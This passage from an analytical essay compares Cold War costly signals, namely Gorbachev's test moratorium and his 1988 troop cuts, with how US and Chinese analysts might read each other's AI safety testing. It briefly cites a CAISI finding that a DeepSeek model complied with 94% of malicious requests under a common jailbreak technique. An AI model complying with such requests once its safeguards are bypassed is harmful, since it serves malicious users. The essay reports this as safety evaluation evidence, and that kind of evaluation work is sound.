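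Seismometers could detect all but small explosions from a distance, so detecting tests was not the main problem. In July 1986, American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, began setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site, but this did not change the Reagan administration's policy.

The moratorium didn't persuade those who controlled the American testing programme, but Congress was more receptive. In August 1986 the House voted to stop funding most American tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union also refrained, but the measure didn't become law.

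### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. It would also withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw units equipped for assault river crossings. These forces would have been valuable in the surprise attack through Germany that NATO had long feared.

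The announcement persuaded more people than the moratorium had, and many Western governments and newspapers welcomed it. But Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over. He thought Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance, and the new administration spent months reviewing its policy. A hostile Soviet Union with a failing economy might also have cut its army to save money and gain time to recover.

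| | Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Troop cuts announced in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to an unrestrained Soviet Union | Slower weapons development, soon after a busy series of tests | Loss of forces suited to a surprise attack |
| Visibility | Good, except for small explosions | Good, because outsiders could watch troops and tanks leave |
| Ease of reversal | High: tests could resume once a device was ready | Lower: rebuilding disbanded divisions would take time |
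| What Americans already believed | Deep distrust, and little experience of Gorbachev | More trust, after four summits, a missile treaty and the start of withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| Response in Washington | The administration refused to join, though the House was sympathetic | Wider approval, but continuing doubts in the new administration |

The troop cuts were harder to reverse than the moratorium and removed forces that NATO particularly feared. But Americans also trusted Gorbachev more in 1988 than in 1985, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in their reaction came from the signal itself.

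Delaying an AI release is like the moratorium because a government can end either overnight. Placing chips under another country's control, as Patell and Guest propose, is more like the troop cuts because it gives up a capability that the rival fears and that would take time to recover.

### What leaders notice and what intelligence services count

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats the end of the Cold War as a success for costly signalling. On his account, Western observers became more trusting as Soviet concessions became more significant, which is how rational observers would respond. The main concessions were the 1987 missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts, and the decision not to save Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

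Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines what evidence leaders and intelligence services used to judge Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies, and who changed their minds. Leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to measure.

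Carter's advisers interpreted the same Soviet conduct differently. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, saw Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa as part of a wider expansion, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were taking advantage of local opportunities. Reagan later came to trust Gorbachev, but his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, remained suspicious.

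Reagan said in Moscow in the spring of 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Gorbachev announced the troop cuts six months later, so they can't explain Reagan's change of mind. Personal meetings may have mattered more, although the Soviet Union had also signed the missile treaty and begun withdrawing from Afghanistan by then. Kydd and Yarhi-Milo could therefore both be partly right about Reagan.

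The troop cuts were better suited than the moratorium to persuading intelligence services, because they reduced numbers that analysts already counted, while the moratorium left every existing missile in place. Even analysts who expected change might have found it hard to say so. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's work on the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee in December 1988 that the agency could not have published a forecast of such cuts, and that people would have demanded his dismissal if it had.

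If the same pattern holds for AI, Trump and Xi may leave a meeting with impressions that their intelligence services don't share. The services are likely to pay more attention to chips, power supplies and what the other side's models can do. They could then count a large testing centre full of advanced chips as an increase in capability.

### How Chinese analysts read American AI

Direct evidence about AI testing is scarce. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they asked officials in either country whether a rival's spending on safety tests changes their view of its intentions. Analysts' writings are the best substitute, but they may not reflect what their governments believe.

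A 2025 Columbia University thesis by Xiao, which Patell and Guest quote, found that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as a sign of American power. AlphaGo was a technical achievement, not a safety measure. An analyst who sees a company's abilities as American strength may not see its caution as American restraint.

Analysts have some reason to connect American AI companies with the state. Patell and Guest point to the Pentagon's 2025 awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Fudan University analysis comes closest to direct evidence on testing, and it placed pre-release testing in the same chain as military and intelligence purchases. This is roughly the opposite of the reassuring interpretation Scharre hopes for, though it is only one university's view.

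Other Chinese scholars stress common interests. When the American and Chinese governments announced that they would resume their dialogue on AI, researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection that opens with the essay "AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters". Scholars can support cooperation on safety without seeing American testing as proof of peaceful intent, and those who take part in dialogues may be more hopeful than military planners.

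### How American analysts read Chinese AI

American analysts often doubt that China's safety rules restrain the work that worries them. The private intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese regulation probably delays products for the public but is unlikely to hold back frontier advances.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more hostile. It says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats advanced AI as a tool of political control and great-power competition. A reader who accepts this will probably see a Chinese testing requirement as another means of control. Xiao found a very similar view of companies as extensions of the state among Chinese military researchers.

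The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links Chinese AI policy to changing economic conditions and China's technological position. Between 2017 and early 2020, for example, Chinese leaders saw AI as a field where state direction could help close the gap with the United States. If such conditions drive policy, strict rules may show that the leadership feels secure enough to regulate, and it may relax them when growth slows, which is a version of the type-shift problem.

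Americans can also test many Chinese models themselves, because developers publish the weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is better evidence about a model's safeguards than a Chinese statement that the developer tested it. But it is evidence of how careful the developer was, and Washington can learn little from it about whether China would use AI to attack.

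The openness that makes these checks possible can also cause alarm. *Red Lines* cites the free availability of powerful Chinese models as one reason for concern. An American analyst could see published weights as a welcome chance to inspect a model or as a reckless release, depending partly on what the analyst already thinks of China.

Surprises about capability may change opinions more than news about safety does. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* says that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or constraints. The state of the competition therefore stays hidden until an event reveals it. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the gap between competitors was much narrower than expected. A safety programme that prevents accidents rarely produces such a revealing event.

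### Mixed signals and several audiences

Governments and companies can send conflicting signals about the same models, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded a version of Claude without safeguards. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that rivalry depends partly on how easily states can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones. When they can't, a company's assurances about its commercial product are weak evidence of how the government will use it.

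Suppose a Chinese analyst starts out 50% confident that the United States is restrained. The analyst thinks an American company's testing programme is twice as likely under a restrained government as under an unrestrained one, and the Pentagon's demand is three times as likely under an unrestrained government. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst's confidence that the United States is restrained should fall to 40%. If the analyst shares the bias that Kim found and treats the testing as only 1.2 times as likely under a restrained government, it falls to 29%.

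Several audiences also read the same signal. American officials may tell Congress that testing protects the country's lead, reassure allies that it will prevent accidents, and tell Beijing that it shows restraint. Takei's results suggest that allies will judge doubtful conduct more generously than rivals will.

The aims behind the signals can also conflict. Yoder notes that a state may need to look determined on one issue and accommodating on another, and that a threat works best when the other side also believes it will be safe if it complies. Washington may want Beijing to believe both that it would fight over Taiwan and that it would never use AI to threaten China's survival. An evaluation showing that an American model can break into well-defended networks would support the first message and weaken the second.
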